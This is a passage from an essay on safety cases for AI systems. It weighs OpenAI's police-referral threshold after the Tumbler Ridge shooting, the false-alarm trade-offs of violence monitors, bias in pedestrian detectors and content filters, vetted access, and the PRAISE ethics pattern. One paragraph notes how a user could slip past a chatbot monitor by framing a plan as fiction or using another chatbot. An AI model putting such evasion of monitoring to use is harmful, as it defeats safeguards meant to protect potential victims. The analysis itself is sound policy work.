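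Who made the decision, and on what advice, is in dispute. Victims and witnesses suing OpenAI in the United States allege that its safety team recommended a referral and that company leaders vetoed it. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that the people making these decisions fail to prioritise safety. He also denies that the executive the plaintiffs hold responsible had any part in the original decision.

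British Columbia also sued, on 21 September, and its lawyers challenge the privacy defence. According to the summary of the complaint in Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, OpenAI already had the user's name, email address and approximate location, and its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. This is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI was not free to contact them, but it does not settle when OpenAI should do so, because the policy left that to the company.

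The attack alone cannot show that the threshold was wrong. The threshold applies to every similar account, so judging it requires knowing how many other accounts looked like this one in June 2025 but belonged to people who never hurt anyone. That figure is missing. Calling the police about all of them would have been an easy choice if there were ten, but not if there were 10,000. Outsiders cannot assess the individual decision either, because OpenAI has refused to show the province the chats, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. It is also uncertain what a referral would have achieved. Police had already visited the family home several times over mental-health concerns, and a report from OpenAI might have changed how officers saw those visits or might just have led to another visit.

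After the attack, OpenAI told Canadian ministers that it had relaxed its criteria for referring accounts to police "several months ago" and would refer the same account if it found it today. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* notes that the company did not say exactly when the change took effect. Under the new criteria, OpenAI can refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Altman later apologised to the town, and the provincial premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

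The published standard barely changed. In June 2025 OpenAI required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and in April 2026 it wrote that it notifies police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But staff now accept different evidence as a sign of that risk. Under almost the same wording, they would now refer a case that they did not refer in 2025. Quoting only the standard therefore tells readers very little about who gets reported. A few anonymised cases just above and below the threshold would be much more informative, as would the rates at which reviewers refer and dismiss cases.

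OpenAI has begun to publish figures on its referrals to law enforcement. It made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 and plans regular reports from early 2027. Rijo points out that the company gave no baseline. Without the number of flags or any account of what police found, the figure could reflect excessive caution or far too little.

Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, would put some of this under public supervision. paNOW's *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) reports that the bill would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, Bruno (2026) supports the bill but opposes requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation, because this would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. He is just as critical of a private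 reporting threshold that nobody can examine.

### What a false-alarm rate means for 10 million people

The table uses invented numbers to show the trade-off in choosing a monitor's threshold. A chatbot has 10 million users, 100 of whom are dangerous. A looser threshold catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. A stricter one catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.01%. The last two rows add human review, assuming that reviewers refer to the police 80% of the dangerous users they see and 1% of the others.

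| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Other users flagged | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 5.7% |
| Dangerous users referred to police | 72 | 48 |
| Other users referred to police | 100 | 10 |

At the looser threshold, the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but more than 99% of its flags are wrong because only one user in 100,000 is dangerous. It catches 30 more dangerous users than it would at the stricter threshold and wrongly flags about 9,000 more people, or about 300 for each additional dangerous user caught.

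Whether it is acceptable to flag 300 people to find one threat depends on what happens to them. If a flag only makes the chatbot more careful in its next answer, it does little harm. If a stranger reads all 300 people's most private conversations, some readers will accept it and some will not. If the police visit all 300, very few will accept it. With human review, the looser threshold means police visit 24 more dangerous users and 90 more harmless ones, which is fewer than four harmless users for each additional dangerous one, but staff must first read about 9,000 more people's conversations.

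Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expected incorrect flagging when ministers pressed OpenAI to tighten its safeguards. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he recalls parents who got into trouble over a photograph of their child in the bath, and innocent people who struggled to get off no-fly lists. He says that any monitoring system has to decide at some point whether a person is role-playing, fantasising or serious, and that society has a right to regulate the result. He does not conclude that companies should stop monitoring.

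An author also has to say what the 30 extra catches are worth, since catching someone is not the same as preventing an attack. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian report based on the German newspaper Bild, describes a man who wrote to ChatGPT about raping and killing his former girlfriend. OpenAI's software flagged the chats, an employee read them, and the company told the FBI. A court later gave him eight years' probation and barred him from contacting her or owning a gun. Nobody can know whether he would have acted. Suppose that one in ten dangerous users would go on to attack someone, and that police would stop half of the attackers they hear about. If all 30 extra catches reached the police, they would prevent 1.5 attacks, with 6,000 false flags for each attack prevented. Given what happened in Tumbler Ridge, many people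 would think that acceptable if trained staff read the flagged chats discreetly.

All of this depends on figures that a developer can only estimate. If there were 1,000 dangerous users instead of 100, the monitor would wrongly flag 30 people for each extra dangerous user it caught, and if there were only ten, it would wrongly flag 3,000. If the monitor has a 0.1% false-alarm rate every month and flags different people each time, it will wrongly flag about 120,000 people in a year. A false-alarm rate reported without a period and a number of users therefore doesn't show how many people would be wrongly flagged.

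The 90% is probably the least stable of the figures. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that past data predict accidents fairly well but deliberate attacks badly, because attackers change their methods. Someone who knows about the monitor can present a plan as a short story or use another chatbot. Harmless users have no reason to adapt, so the monitor keeps raising false alarms while catching fewer attackers. Qi and colleagues also warn against dismissing a safeguard because a determined opponent can beat it, and that seems right here, since the Tumbler Ridge attacker was not careful enough to avoid the software in June 2025.

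Some harmless users will instead adapt by saying less. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes users' anger at learning that staff might read their chats and pass them to the police. A person frightened by their own violent thoughts might once have told the chatbot and been given a crisis line number. If they now keep quiet, monitoring has reduced safety as well as privacy. No one seems to have measured how often this happens.

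### Ways to soften the conflict

The choice between the two thresholds is partly artificial, because a developer can add a second automated check before any person reads a flagged chat. Suppose a slower, more thorough model rereads the looser monitor's 10,090 flags in context, clears 90% of the false ones and mistakenly clears five of the dangerous users. Staff then read about 1,085 people's conversations, 85 of whom are dangerous. The stricter threshold exposes nearly as many people to staff and catches only 60. It is no longer on the Pareto frontier described in the previous section. However, the two models may make the same mistakes. If both mistake crime fiction for planning, the second will clear far fewer than 90% of the false flags, so the developer has to measure the second model's error rate on chats that the first has already flagged.

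Aggregated analysis protects privacy better, but it cannot pick out dangerous users. Anthropic's Clio, for instance, groups conversations by topic and shows analysts summaries of the groups. An analyst can learn that many people are asking about a certain weapon without reading anyone's chat, which helps in deciding which safeguards to build. However, a summary broad enough to hide individuals will also hide 100 dangerous people among 10 million. If the developer wants to act on a worrying group, someone has to examine the individual accounts.

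Keeping logs only briefly limits what can leak and what others can demand. A separate Canadian bill, for example, would make providers of electronic services keep more metadata (records about a message, as opposed to its content) and would let officials demand some information without a warrant. By November 2026, it had passed the House of Commons and drawn amendments from the Senate. In The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026), a campaigner objects to a "filing cabinet" of sensitive data on millions of people not suspected of a crime. The government replies that Canada is the only G7 country without such a law and that the bill balances safety and privacy. Whoever is right, a developer that keeps logs for safety cannot promise that only its safety team will use them.

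Deleting logs quickly also has drawbacks for safety. OpenAI writes that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or several conversations. This probably matters more with more capable models, since a skilled attacker can split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces. After Tumbler Ridge, the Canadian government asked OpenAI to re-examine cases the company had flagged earlier, which is possible only if it still has the logs.

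The usual compromise is to delete ordinary chats soon and keep flagged ones for longer. But with the looser monitor, more than 99% of the people whose chats were flagged would be harmless, and the developer would be storing the most alarming-looking things they ever typed. Deleting a chat once a reviewer clears it would solve that, but nobody could look at it again when the criteria change. A developer could perhaps keep a small random sample of cleared chats, with the names removed, to check its reviewers' work.

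Other safeguards reveal nothing to anyone. A chatbot can refuse, try to calm the user or suggest a crisis line, and Rijo reports that OpenAI can now end chats that are fixated on violence. These measures limit the user's freedom rather than their privacy. Enforcing a ban requires some identification of users, although in June 2025 a ban may have looked like the option that respected the user's privacy most. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooting. The company has since promised to get better at detecting repeat offenders, which requires recognising people across accounts.

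Consent can reduce the conflict between safety and privacy in cases of self-harm. In April 2026 OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact, whom the company can notify when they may need support. The message is much less of an intrusion because the user picks the person in advance. This approach does not work for planned violence against others, since someone planning to attack a school will not nominate a contact to be alerted about it.

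### Necessity and proportionality

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation provides a standard for choices like these. It limits companies to the personal data they need for a stated purpose and makes them assess whether high-risk processing is necessary and proportionate. In practice, this means asking whether the measure serves its purpose, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the remaining intrusion.

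Canadian constitutional law has similar tests for governments, which matter here because Bill C-34 would make some safeguards legal duties. Department of Justice Canada's statement on the bill's effects on rights, *Bill C-34* (2026), explains that a search must intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary. It also describes a law as grossly disproportionate if its effects on life, liberty or security are "completely out of sync" with its purpose.

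The looser monitor plausibly serves its purpose, since it finds most of the dangerous users, though the author still needs evidence that finding them prevents violence. The stricter threshold is less intrusive but misses 30 people whom the looser one catches, so it does not do as well, and the looser monitor does not fail the necessity test on that ground. Having staff read the chats of all 10,090 flagged users is harder to justify as necessary, because the second automated check removes about 9,000 of those users and loses only five dangerous ones. A strict reader could reply that losing five means the check does not do as well either, but the word "reasonably" in the Canadian test leaves room for a small loss. An author who relies on that word should disclose the five missed users.

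The next question is whether catching those five dangerous users is proportionate. Staff would have to read the chats of about 9,000 more harmless people, or 1,800 for each dangerous user, which is much harder to defend than the 300 in the original comparison. It is still not absurd if the danger is a school shooting, and the law does not set a number at which it would become absurd. Referral to the police needs a separate assessment with a higher threshold, because wrongly referring someone does far more harm than wrongly reading their chats.

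ALARP, the safety engineer's test of "grossly disproportionate" effort, can pull in the opposite direction. Loosening a threshold costs the developer little beyond reviewers' wages, so if the author counts only the company's effort, ALARP will nearly always favour more monitoring. The users' loss of privacy has to go on the same side of the scale as the wages. In Goal Structuring Notation, the branch for this monitor could look like this:

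- Goal: the privacy cost of monitoring for violence is necessary and proportionate.
  - Context: the number of users, the period, the definition of "dangerous", and who sees a chat at each stage.
  - Strategy: argue separately over scanning, storage, staff review and referral to police.
- Goal, under that strategy: staff read no more people's chats than they reasonably need to.
  - Evidence: catches and false flags for every design the team tried, including those it rejected.
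- Goal, under the same strategy: the benefit of referrals justifies the harm to people whom the company wrongly reports.
  - Evidence: what police found after past referrals, and an independent check on a sample of the cases that reviewers dismissed.

The last item will be the hardest to get, because police may never tell the company what they found.

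## Weighing safety against fairness

If 4,000 of the roughly 10,000 people the looser monitor wrongly flagged spoke the same minority dialect, that group would receive a share of the false flags far out of proportion to its size.

A safety case must address two fairness questions. The first is who bears the residual risk, for example which pedestrians a robotaxi fails to detect. The second is whom the safeguards exclude, whether by a filter's mistake or by the developer's choice. A chatbot could be equally safe for everyone who can use it and still block most speakers of one language.

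### Whom pedestrian detectors miss

The worry that self-driving cars detect dark-skinned pedestrians less well comes largely from *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019). The researchers labelled pedestrians by skin tone in a large set of American driving images and found that detectors were worse at detecting those with darker skin. Neither the time of day nor objects blocking the view explained the difference.

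Later results are more mixed. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States. Two annotators marked each pedestrian's apparent age and gender, and the American images already had skin-tone labels. The table gives the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over the detectors.

| Comparison | Missed | Missed | Gap |
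|---|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 43.9% | 23.8% | 20.1 points |
| Darker and lighter skin | 29.7% | 30.2% | 0.4 points, not significant |
| Women and men, all images | 21.5% | 20.3% | 1.2 points, not significant |
| Women and men, at night | 36.6% | 33.2% | 3.4 points |

Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often than darker-skinned people. The age gap was much more consistent and was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, even though the images contained only 591 labelled children. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image. These figures are better for comparing groups than for predicting injuries, because a car takes many images a second and may have other sensors, so it can miss someone in one image and still avoid a collision.

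Newer studies do not settle how skin tone affects detection. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of image data, found that the detector YOLO11 does better on people with darker skin, but it tested YOLO11 on general photographs, not street scenes. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) report that face detection performs notably worse on the faces of Black people. An author therefore can't cite the 2019 result as if it described every detector, or use the later averages as a reason to skip the test.

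The groups at risk may be ones nobody thought to label. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) studied the posture of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*. Detectors were more likely to miss people seen from the side, which is how a driver usually sees someone crossing the road.

A self-driving car can also detect a pedestrian correctly and still fail to stop. Some researchers now use language models to make driving decisions. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models on 3,157 written street scenes in which someone is about to cross, then added a single fact about the pedestrian and changed nothing else. Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped 92% of the time when the text gave no gender, 61% when the pedestrian was a woman, and 10% when the pedestrian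 was paralysed. All four models stopped less often for paralysed people, although Llama-3.1 still stopped 95% of the time.

The paralysis result may partly reflect an unusual scene, since a model could reasonably assign a low probability to a paralysed person being about to walk into the road. That doesn't explain the gender gap, and it is a weak justification for driving on. The models are also small or old, and none is a driving product. Still, a safety case that reports equal detection rates would miss this problem.

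### Whom filters block, and whom they fail to protect

Research on language filters began with over-blocking. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports a 2019 finding that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The problem persists in at least some filters. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) took 4,616 prompts for image generators, about half of them harmless, and used a language model to rewrite each in five English dialects. One open-source filter, NSFW-T, flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate was almost unchanged for Indian English and fell to 8.0% for Jamaican English.

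Unfamiliar spelling does not seem to cause the filter's false flags on dialect prompts. Kim and colleagues added enough random typos to the standard prompts to make them differ from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did, but the number of false flags hardly changed.

OpenAI's moderation service instead missed a larger share of harmful prompts in Jamaican English than in standard English, catching 25.4% compared with 30.0%. It flagged almost no harmless prompts in any dialect, so someone who checked only for wrongful blocking would call it fair.

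Sabadin and colleagues found a more extreme case of this when they tested five open systems in eleven languages. They used hateful statements without slurs or insults, and harmless statements that resemble hate, such as a sentence quoting abuse in order to condemn it. These are some of the results for the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B:

| Language | Harmless statements flagged | Hateful statements missed |
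|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% |

On the first column alone, Hindi speakers get the best treatment of anyone. The model flags little of what they write because it understands little of it. (The test is deliberately hard, and the model's makers built it to judge requests to chatbots, so the rates say little about ordinary conversation. Two of the three authors work for a company that builds safety systems of its own.)

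Some apparent gaps come from the test. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 cases per language would still show a gap of about nine points between the best and worst by chance. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups, but the excess fell to 3.6 points when the wording was matched. Eight of the 13 false flags involved slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, and the benchmark included such items only for certain groups.

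That explains the figure but doesn't justify the filter, because people who use reclaimed slurs still have their posts removed. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of this kind of speech, discusses suppression rates as high as 100%. Religious speech is also at risk. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra could flag Arabic discussions of modesty as sexist, while smaller specialised models with similar overall scores could miss kindly worded sexism.

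There is little evidence about professions. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that blocklists suppress non-pornographic material from sex educators and sex workers. The same audit found that widely used guardrails often disagree about what to flag, so one product may block a nurse's or teacher's request while another allows it.

Some evidence contradicts the claim that dialect speakers get blocked. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) collected over 24,000 responses from two open models on topics such as religion and politics. Users who said they were Black got more refusals. When the request was in African American English and gave no identity, refusals fell almost to zero, but the answers were less cautious and more negative. A safety case author who has heard that dialect speakers get blocked could easily test for excess refusals and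 miss this change in the answers.

Retraining on a small amount of dialect data can remove some of these gaps. Kim and colleagues trained a filter only on standard English and found an average gap of 11.5 points in false flags between standard English and dialect prompts. When dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data, the gap fell below 0.2 points. The same language model wrote the training and test prompts, so the gap would probably be harder to close for real speakers. Still, a developer who hasn't tried this can hardly call the unfairness unavoidable.

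### Three ways to share out the harm

Some gaps remain after the cheap repairs, and then somebody has to choose how to distribute the risk. In this invented example, a robotaxi company serves a town where 90,000 people walk and 10,000 use wheelchairs. It has three designs:

| Design | Walkers harmed | Wheelchair users harmed | Total harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 (0.8 per 1,000) | 28 (2.8 per 1,000) | 100 |
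| B | 99 (1.1 per 1,000) | 11 (1.1 per 1,000) | 110 |
| C | 72 (0.8 per 1,000) | 14 (1.4 per 1,000) | 86 |

Design C needs street recordings of local wheelchair users, labelled as such. Leave that aside for a moment.

Minimizing total harm means choosing C, or A if C is unavailable. Equalizing risk means choosing B. Giving priority to the worst-off has a strict and a moderate version. The strict version means choosing the design whose highest-risk group faces the lowest risk, which is again B, because 1.1 is less than 1.4.

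The moderate version gives extra weight to harm in the worse-off group but still counts harm to everyone else. Moving from A to B spares 17 wheelchair users and harms 27 more walkers, so B is better than A if each wheelchair user's injury counts as at least 1.6 walkers' injuries, a weight many people would accept. Moving from C to B also harms 27 more walkers but spares only three wheelchair users, so B is better than C only if the weight is above nine. An author who leaves out C therefore makes B look far more reasonable than it is.

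Authors who appeal to the worst-off also have to say in what respect those people are worst off. Curto and Comim (2023), in *Fairness*, illustrate John Rawls's theory of justice with a recruitment algorithm that favours applicants from poorer areas. That preference is based on a judgement about people's lives as a whole. Wheelchair users would probably count as worst off on that basis as well as in their risk from the car. If the 10,000 were instead residents of a wealthy suburb with confusing junctions, they would still face the higher risk but have a much weaker claim to extra weight.

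The standard objection to equality is that a developer can achieve it by making some people worse off and nobody better off, which philosophers call levelling down. A design D that harmed 2.8 people per thousand in both groups would equalise the risks, but it would harm 280 people and leave wheelchair users no safer than under A. B is partly a case of levelling down. It does make wheelchair users safer, but it achieves some of its equality by increasing the risk to walkers.

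A real detector can have a smaller gap between its miss rates for children and adults and still miss more of both. In the results from Li and colleagues, CSP missed 50.4% of children and 37.7% of adults, while Cascade RCNN missed 26.6% of children and 5.1% of adults. CSP has the smaller gap, 12.7 percentage points against 21.4, so choosing by the gap alone would mean picking the detector that misses nearly twice as many children.

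A safety case should give each group's rate as well as the difference between them. *InsightBoard* (Chen and Grant, 2026) demonstrates a tool that tracks such gaps while a detector trains on driving images. The detector initially scored 94.8% for men in daylight and 59.3% for women at night. After adjustments, the gap fell from 35 points to 18 and the overall score from 85.2% to 83.1%. The paper does not give the two groups' scores after the adjustments, so a reader can't tell how much of the change came from better detection of women at night and how much from worse detection of men in daylight.

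Common rules of thumb for fairness are nearly useless for rare harms. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) describe two such rules. One says the disadvantaged group should get the good outcome at least 80% as often as the other group, and the other says the two groups' rates should differ by no more than ten percentage points. Under design A, 99.92% of walkers and 99.72% of wheelchair users come to no harm. The design easily passes both tests, although a wheelchair user is three and a half times as likely to be hurt. Luo and colleagues also asked 26 people without AI training to set limits for a credit-scoring system, and the participants mostly wanted stricter limits than experts use.

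Here too, chance could easily explain the difference between 14 and 11 injured wheelchair users if the company's figures came from one trial with the whole town. The drop from 28 to 14 is more convincing. Under either equal risk or strict priority, the company would choose B over C, knowingly adding 27 injuries among walkers for a benefit that the evidence barely supports. A longer trial might establish that benefit, but the company would have to run one before relying on it.

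### Why measuring unfairness can cost privacy

Design C is better than A for wheelchair users and no worse for walkers. Choosing it would be easy if the company didn't have to record disabled people in public, label them, and keep the recordings long enough to train and test the car. Some of those people would rather not be in a database of disabled residents.

Small groups also bear more of this burden. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that a tester needs about 200 cases per group to have a good chance of detecting an error rate of 20% in one group when the others have 10%. That number doesn't shrink with the group, so the test would involve one in 50 wheelchair users but only one in 450 walkers. Studying rare injuries would require far larger samples.

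Developers cannot detect a gap between demographic groups without labels. Moussi and colleagues call the shortage of labelled faces a key obstacle to studying bias, and they labelled 16,256 images by hand for perceived ethnicity and sex. In Chen and Grant's pilot data, nearly two-thirds of the skin-tone labels were "unknown". Privacy safeguards can also interfere with fairness tests. Yoldas and colleagues had to exclude GPT-4o from their image tests because it refused to guess people's ethnicity or gender.

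European law treats some of this data as especially sensitive. The "special categories" in the General Data Protection Regulation include health, ethnic origin and religion, and companies need a specific legal ground to use them. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the provider of a high-risk system to process such data exceptionally, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The conditions are demanding:

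- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse, applies strong security such as pseudonyms, and controls and documents who has access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was necessary and why other data would not do.

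The first condition will often decide the matter. Kim and colleagues measured a dialect gap without collecting anyone's speech, so a developer with a similar filter would struggle to justify gathering real messages by ethnicity, at least for a first test. The robotaxi company could ask volunteers to cross a test track in wheelchairs and get their explicit consent, which is a separate ground under data-protection law. If that brought the risk down to 1.4 per thousand, the company would not need to record residents. Age is not a special category, so the age gap in pedestrian detection, which is the best documented, is one of the easier gaps to study lawfully.

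The 2024 text of the Act leaves road vehicles mostly to vehicle-approval law, so a robotaxi company could not simply rely on Article 10. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of its Digital Omnibus, to move the Article 10 permission to a new Article 4a and extend it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. Parliament and the Council amended the Omnibus before it became law in 2026, so a safety case should quote the amended Act, rather than the 2024 text or the proposal, on who may now use the permission and how strict the necessity test is.

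### Vetted access

Filters exclude people by mistake, but developers also exclude people deliberately through vetted access. The public gets a version of a model that refuses the riskiest requests, while people the developer has checked get fuller access. For example, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber features in 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable are versions of one model.

Attackers and defenders ask for the same things, such as help finding a flaw in a hospital's software, so a developer that judges only the words has to refuse both or help both. The argument for vetting is that a developer that knows who is asking can sometimes tell them apart. Releasing the model in stages also gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. The same reasoning applies to biology, where a question about a pathogen may come from a vaccine researcher.

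Vetting tends to measure how established applicants are, which is only loosely related to how safe they are. A bank's security team has a company address, a legal department and someone to fill in the application form. A volunteer who maintains a small program used by thousands of companies may have none of these. Suppose 800 legitimate applicants come from large organisations and 200 work independently, and the developer admits 95% of the first group and 40% of the second. The developer can truthfully report that it admitted 84% of legitimate applicants, even though it turned away 60% of those who work independently.

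The three rules for distributing harm give different answers here too. Least total harm favours admitting whoever protects the most people, which may mean both large software companies and that volunteer. Priority to the worst-off favours admitting small hospitals and charities, because attackers can hurt them badly and they have little money for defence. Equal access means admitting everyone or no one, and admitting no one is levelling down if vetted defenders would have used the model well.

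A small hospital may gain little from access to the model because it has no staff who could use it. It needs the software fixes that others make with the model. Protecting such organisations matters more than giving them access, so a developer could require the organisations it admits to share fixes promptly with everyone who runs the affected software. This works less well for biology, where excluded researchers lose the chance to do the work and others can't make up for that by sharing a fix.

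A safety case that relies on vetting should report admissions and refusals by type of organisation and by country, give the reasons for refusals, and explain how to appeal. It should also state what would lead the developer to widen access, since a temporary restriction with no end condition can easily become permanent. Someone other than the sales team should decide who gets access, because the organisations that find it easiest to prove they are trustworthy are often the developer's largest customers, and a strong security tool gives them an advantage over competitors who are still waiting.

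## Deciding which value gives way and justifying it

Measuring a trade-off eliminates the bad options and quantifies the rest. But measurement can't settle whether catching five more dangerous users justifies reading 9,000 more people's chats, or whether sparing three wheelchair users justifies injuring 27 more walkers. Somebody has to choose, and the safety case has to give reasons that the people who lose out can examine.

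PRAISE, the ethics pattern at the top of the BIG argument, is a template for giving those reasons. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) explains it with an imaginary robotaxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to destinations in an area five miles wide. The top claim is that using the robotaxis will be ethically acceptable for their intended purpose in their intended context. The justice argument sits directly under this claim. Its goal is an equitable distribution of benefits, tolerable residual risks and tolerable constraints on autonomy among everyone affected. "Equitable" here means treating people fairly in light of the injustices and differences that already exist between groups, which is not the same as treating them equally.

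### Filling in the matrices

The author records benefits, residual risks and constraints on autonomy in three matrices. For each benefit to each group, the author records what kind it is, how likely it is and how much it matters to that group. The author does the same for each risk, but records how severe it is instead of how much it matters. The likelihoods need evidence, and somebody has to keep monitoring them while the service runs. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". For example, the company can't justify a real risk of injuring pedestrians by citing cleaner air if it only hopes that its cars will reduce pollution.

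The autonomy matrix covers only people in direct contact with the system. For each group, the author checks whether the system nudges people unduly, misleads them, responds to what they care about, has their informed consent, and lets them stop it if it malfunctions. For example, a woman alone in a robotaxi at night might not want it to pick up a drunken stag party, however efficient the shared route is.

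Porter and colleagues leave the three matrices blank. The table below combines small versions of them. Most entries follow their discussion, but the ratings are invented.

| Group | Benefits | Residual risks | Constraints on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier travel (likely, large); lower fares (likely, moderate) | Injury in a crash (rare, severe); the company knows their trips (certain, moderate) | Cannot choose who shares the car |
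| Pedestrians | Fewer collisions than with human drivers (likely, large) | Injury (rare, severe); cameras film them (certain, small) | Cannot refuse filming; may be unable to stop a faulty car |
| Residents | Cleaner air (possible, small) | Cheaper transport disappears (possible, severe for some); cameras film their homes (certain, moderate) | May have to change daily habits to suit the cars |
| Taxi drivers | None identified | Loss of income (likely, severe) | Share the road with cars they did not agree to |

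The "None identified" entry comes from the paper's own lists, which include taxi drivers among the people at risk but not among the beneficiaries.

PRAISE treats both safety and privacy as matters of avoiding harm and puts both in the risk column, so a conflict between them can occur within a single cell. For example, keeping more video might reduce the risk that pedestrians are hit but increase the risk that they are traced. An author who summarised that cell as "low risk" would hide the trade-off.

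### No group bears only risk

The first test of the distribution is claim JG3 in the template, that the author has eliminated problematic combinations of roles. No group should bear only risk. Anyone who bears risk for a minimal benefit should be compensated, and nobody at risk should have their autonomy unduly constrained. The distribution already fails this test for taxi drivers, and it could also fail for pedestrians if the robotaxis turn out to be only slightly safer than human drivers.

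An author can respond by changing the streets, the cars or how the company uses them, or by arranging compensation. If the problem remains, the default is not to deploy. Porter and colleagues call this a "working assumption", but it is unusually firm for an ethics framework, because even a large benefit to everyone else does not override it.

Suppose that passengers make 400,000 trips a year and save £3 on each, while 200 drivers each lose £5,000 a year. Passengers gain £1.2 million and drivers lose £1 million. Judged by the total alone, the service could start without compensating the drivers, because the city is £200,000 better off, but under JG3 it could not. A levy of £2.50 a trip would cover the drivers' losses and still leave passengers 50p a trip better off, as long as it didn't deter many of them. If the drivers' losses came to £2 million, the passengers' savings could not cover them,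 and the company or the council would have to pay the difference or drop the plan.

Porter and colleagues suggest retraining or redeployment for the drivers. This seems reasonable if there are jobs for them, though a 60-year-old driver might well prefer the money.

Taken literally, the test would also block a lot of ordinary commerce. A new supermarket can ruin a grocer who gets nothing from it, and few people think it owes the grocer compensation. A defender of PRAISE could reply that competition alone is not a wrong, but that it is different if the drivers borrowed money to buy licences from the same council that now approves the robotaxis. That is a good reply, but the author then has to decide which losses count before applying the test, and the template has no rule for that.

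The result also depends on how the author divides people into groups. Most taxi drivers probably live in the city, so an author who listed them under "residents" could count cleaner air as a benefit to them, and they would no longer be a group that bears only risk.

The test comes from Hansson's method of ethical risk analysis, but PRAISE leaves out the method's separate role for decision-makers, which seems worth keeping. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025), which applies the method to a blockchain technology, sorts people by whether they are exposed to the risk, benefit from it or make the decisions. It treats deciding and benefiting without matching exposure as a warning sign, because this encourages risk-taking. The roles in PRAISE are beneficiary, risk-bearer and person whose autonomy is at risk. The robotaxi company decides how cautiously its cars drive and collects the fares,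 while pedestrians suffer the injuries. Since the company bears some financial and legal risk, nothing in JG3 would flag this imbalance. Adding a column for who decides would solve this.

### Existing inequalities

A group can benefit from the robotaxis and still fall further behind everyone else. Wheelchair users who cannot get into the cars still benefit from cleaner air, so they do not bear only risk, but they miss out on the easier travel that their neighbours gain. JG4, the claim that the system does not entrench existing inequalities, covers this problem. Porter and colleagues also give the example of low-income residents who have to travel further for affordable transport because of the new service.

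The company's own records will contain only some of the evidence for this claim. They can show how long wheelchair users wait for a suitable car compared with other passengers, but not that the robotaxis took a fifth of the passengers from a bus route that barely covered its costs, or that the bus company then cancelled the evening service. People who can afford a robotaxi would hardly notice the cancellation, but a hospital cleaner on a late shift would. An author therefore needs data from the bus company and the council, covering the periods before and after the launch.

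It is not quite clear what counts as entrenching an inequality. If wheelchair users waited twice as long as other people for an ordinary taxi and now wait twice as long for a robotaxi, the service has not widened the gap, but it has extended it to a new form of transport when fixing it would have been relatively cheap. An author should state which comparison the claim relies on. The three ways of distributing harm discussed earlier, under fairness, can help decide how large a gap is tolerable.

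Porter and colleagues state the no-deployment default only for problematic roles. When a service would entrench inequality, they call for adjustments but do not say what should happen if the adjustments don't work. Presumably the case then fails, because its author cannot claim that the overall distribution is equitable while one of the supporting claims is false.

### Reaching agreement

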